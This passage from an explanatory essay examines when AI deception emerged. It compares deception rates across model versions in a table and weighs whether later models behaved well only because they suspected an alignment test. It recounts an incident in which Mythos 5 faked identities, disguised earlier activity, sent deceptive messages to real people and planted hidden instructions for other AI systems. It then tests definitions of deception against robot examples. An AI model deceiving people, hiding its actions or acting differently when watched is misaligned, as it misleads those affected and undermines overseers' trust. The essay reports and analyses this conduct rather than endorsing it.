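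| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. When Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, the main objection in their reasoning was usually practical, such as being unable to create an account, rather than that an attack would be wrong. Greater capability may therefore raise the rate partly by giving models the means to carry out a deception. Designers build those means into an engineered deceiver, which is another reason its simplicity is a poor guide to when other systems will start to deceive.

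The low rates for Anthropic's later models could mean that the company had trained them better. But those models also suspected much more often that they were taking an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If a model behaved well only because it thought someone was checking, that would resemble what Bostrom predicted. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart. (GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for a different reason, since in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.)

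Biologists face a similar problem when they compare animals' abilities. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on using robots to study behaviour, takes the evolved robots as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour can appear at low levels of complexity. It proposes comparing how complex a deception is, or how far it transfers to new contexts, instead of asking only whether it occurs. It makes the same point about tool use. Crows and apes both use tools, but apes use a wider range of objects in more varied situations.

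The systems differ widely in the breadth of their deception. The squirrel robot deceives in only one way, in response to one trigger. The trained path planner can deceive on maps it has never encountered, but only through its choice of route. In the July incident, Mythos 5 faked identities, disguised its earlier activity, sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, all while pursuing a task that required none of this. A low threshold for deception in general doesn't rule out a much higher one for deception this broad.

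### What the definitions count

When AI deception began also depends on the definition. Bond and Robinson's definition is broad enough to cover a camouflaged grasshopper, so a deceiver needs almost no capability to meet it. It includes the evolved robots if their lights led others away from the food.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception in their survey *AI deception* (2024) as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They are interested in systems that learned to deceive during training, but their definition requires only that the false beliefs follow a regular pattern and that the pursuit of another outcome explains it. The system need not have beliefs or intentions. The simulated hand qualifies if it regularly fooled its evaluators, because training rewarded their approval rather than an accurate impression. One faked account would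 not establish a pattern for Mythos 5, so the replays and the 100 scenarios matter more here than the original incident.

Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), set out a stricter definition, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* has a false belief about the proposition, and
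3. *S* does not believe the proposition.

The definition treats intention and belief as matters of behaviour, so it can apply to a program. In a war game, for example, *S* is either weak or strong and can defend or retreat, and *T* attacks only if *S* retreats. When a weak *S* defends, *T* acts as though *S* were strong. We can test whether *S* intended this by asking what it would do if *T* held off whatever *S* did. A weak *S* would then do better to be honest and retreat. It bluffs only because the bluff affects *T*'s decision, so the bluff is intentional.

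The hiding robot passes this test. If the seeker were certain to search the right-hand corridor, the hider's outcome would depend only on its own choice, so interdependence (α) would be 0 and, under Wagner and Arkin's rule, the robot would not deceive. The squirrel robot fails the test because it would start its false patrol on detecting any competitor, even one certain never to steal.

A single evolved robot also fails, because its connection strengths are fixed and it would keep the same lighting habits however its neighbours reacted. But the population did adjust in Mitri and colleagues' experiment, where selection against lighting up near the food weakened as other robots stopped responding to the light. Whether there was an intention therefore depends on whether the agent is the robot or the evolving population. The same question applies to the simulated hand, where the agent could be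 the trained program or the training process.

Mythos 5 probably meets the conditions about its own intention and belief, because it invented people and used their fake identities to influence the maintainer's decision. Its claim that the maintainer was simulated doesn't change that. But the maintainer rejected the code, so the episode was attempted deception unless the maintainer believed the identities were real.

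Ward and colleagues' stricter definition still includes simple engineered machines. The hiding robot of 2010 meets its conditions more clearly than the robots that evolved to mislead without being instructed to. Excluding the hiding robot would require a further condition about where the intention came from, and none of the three definitions has one.
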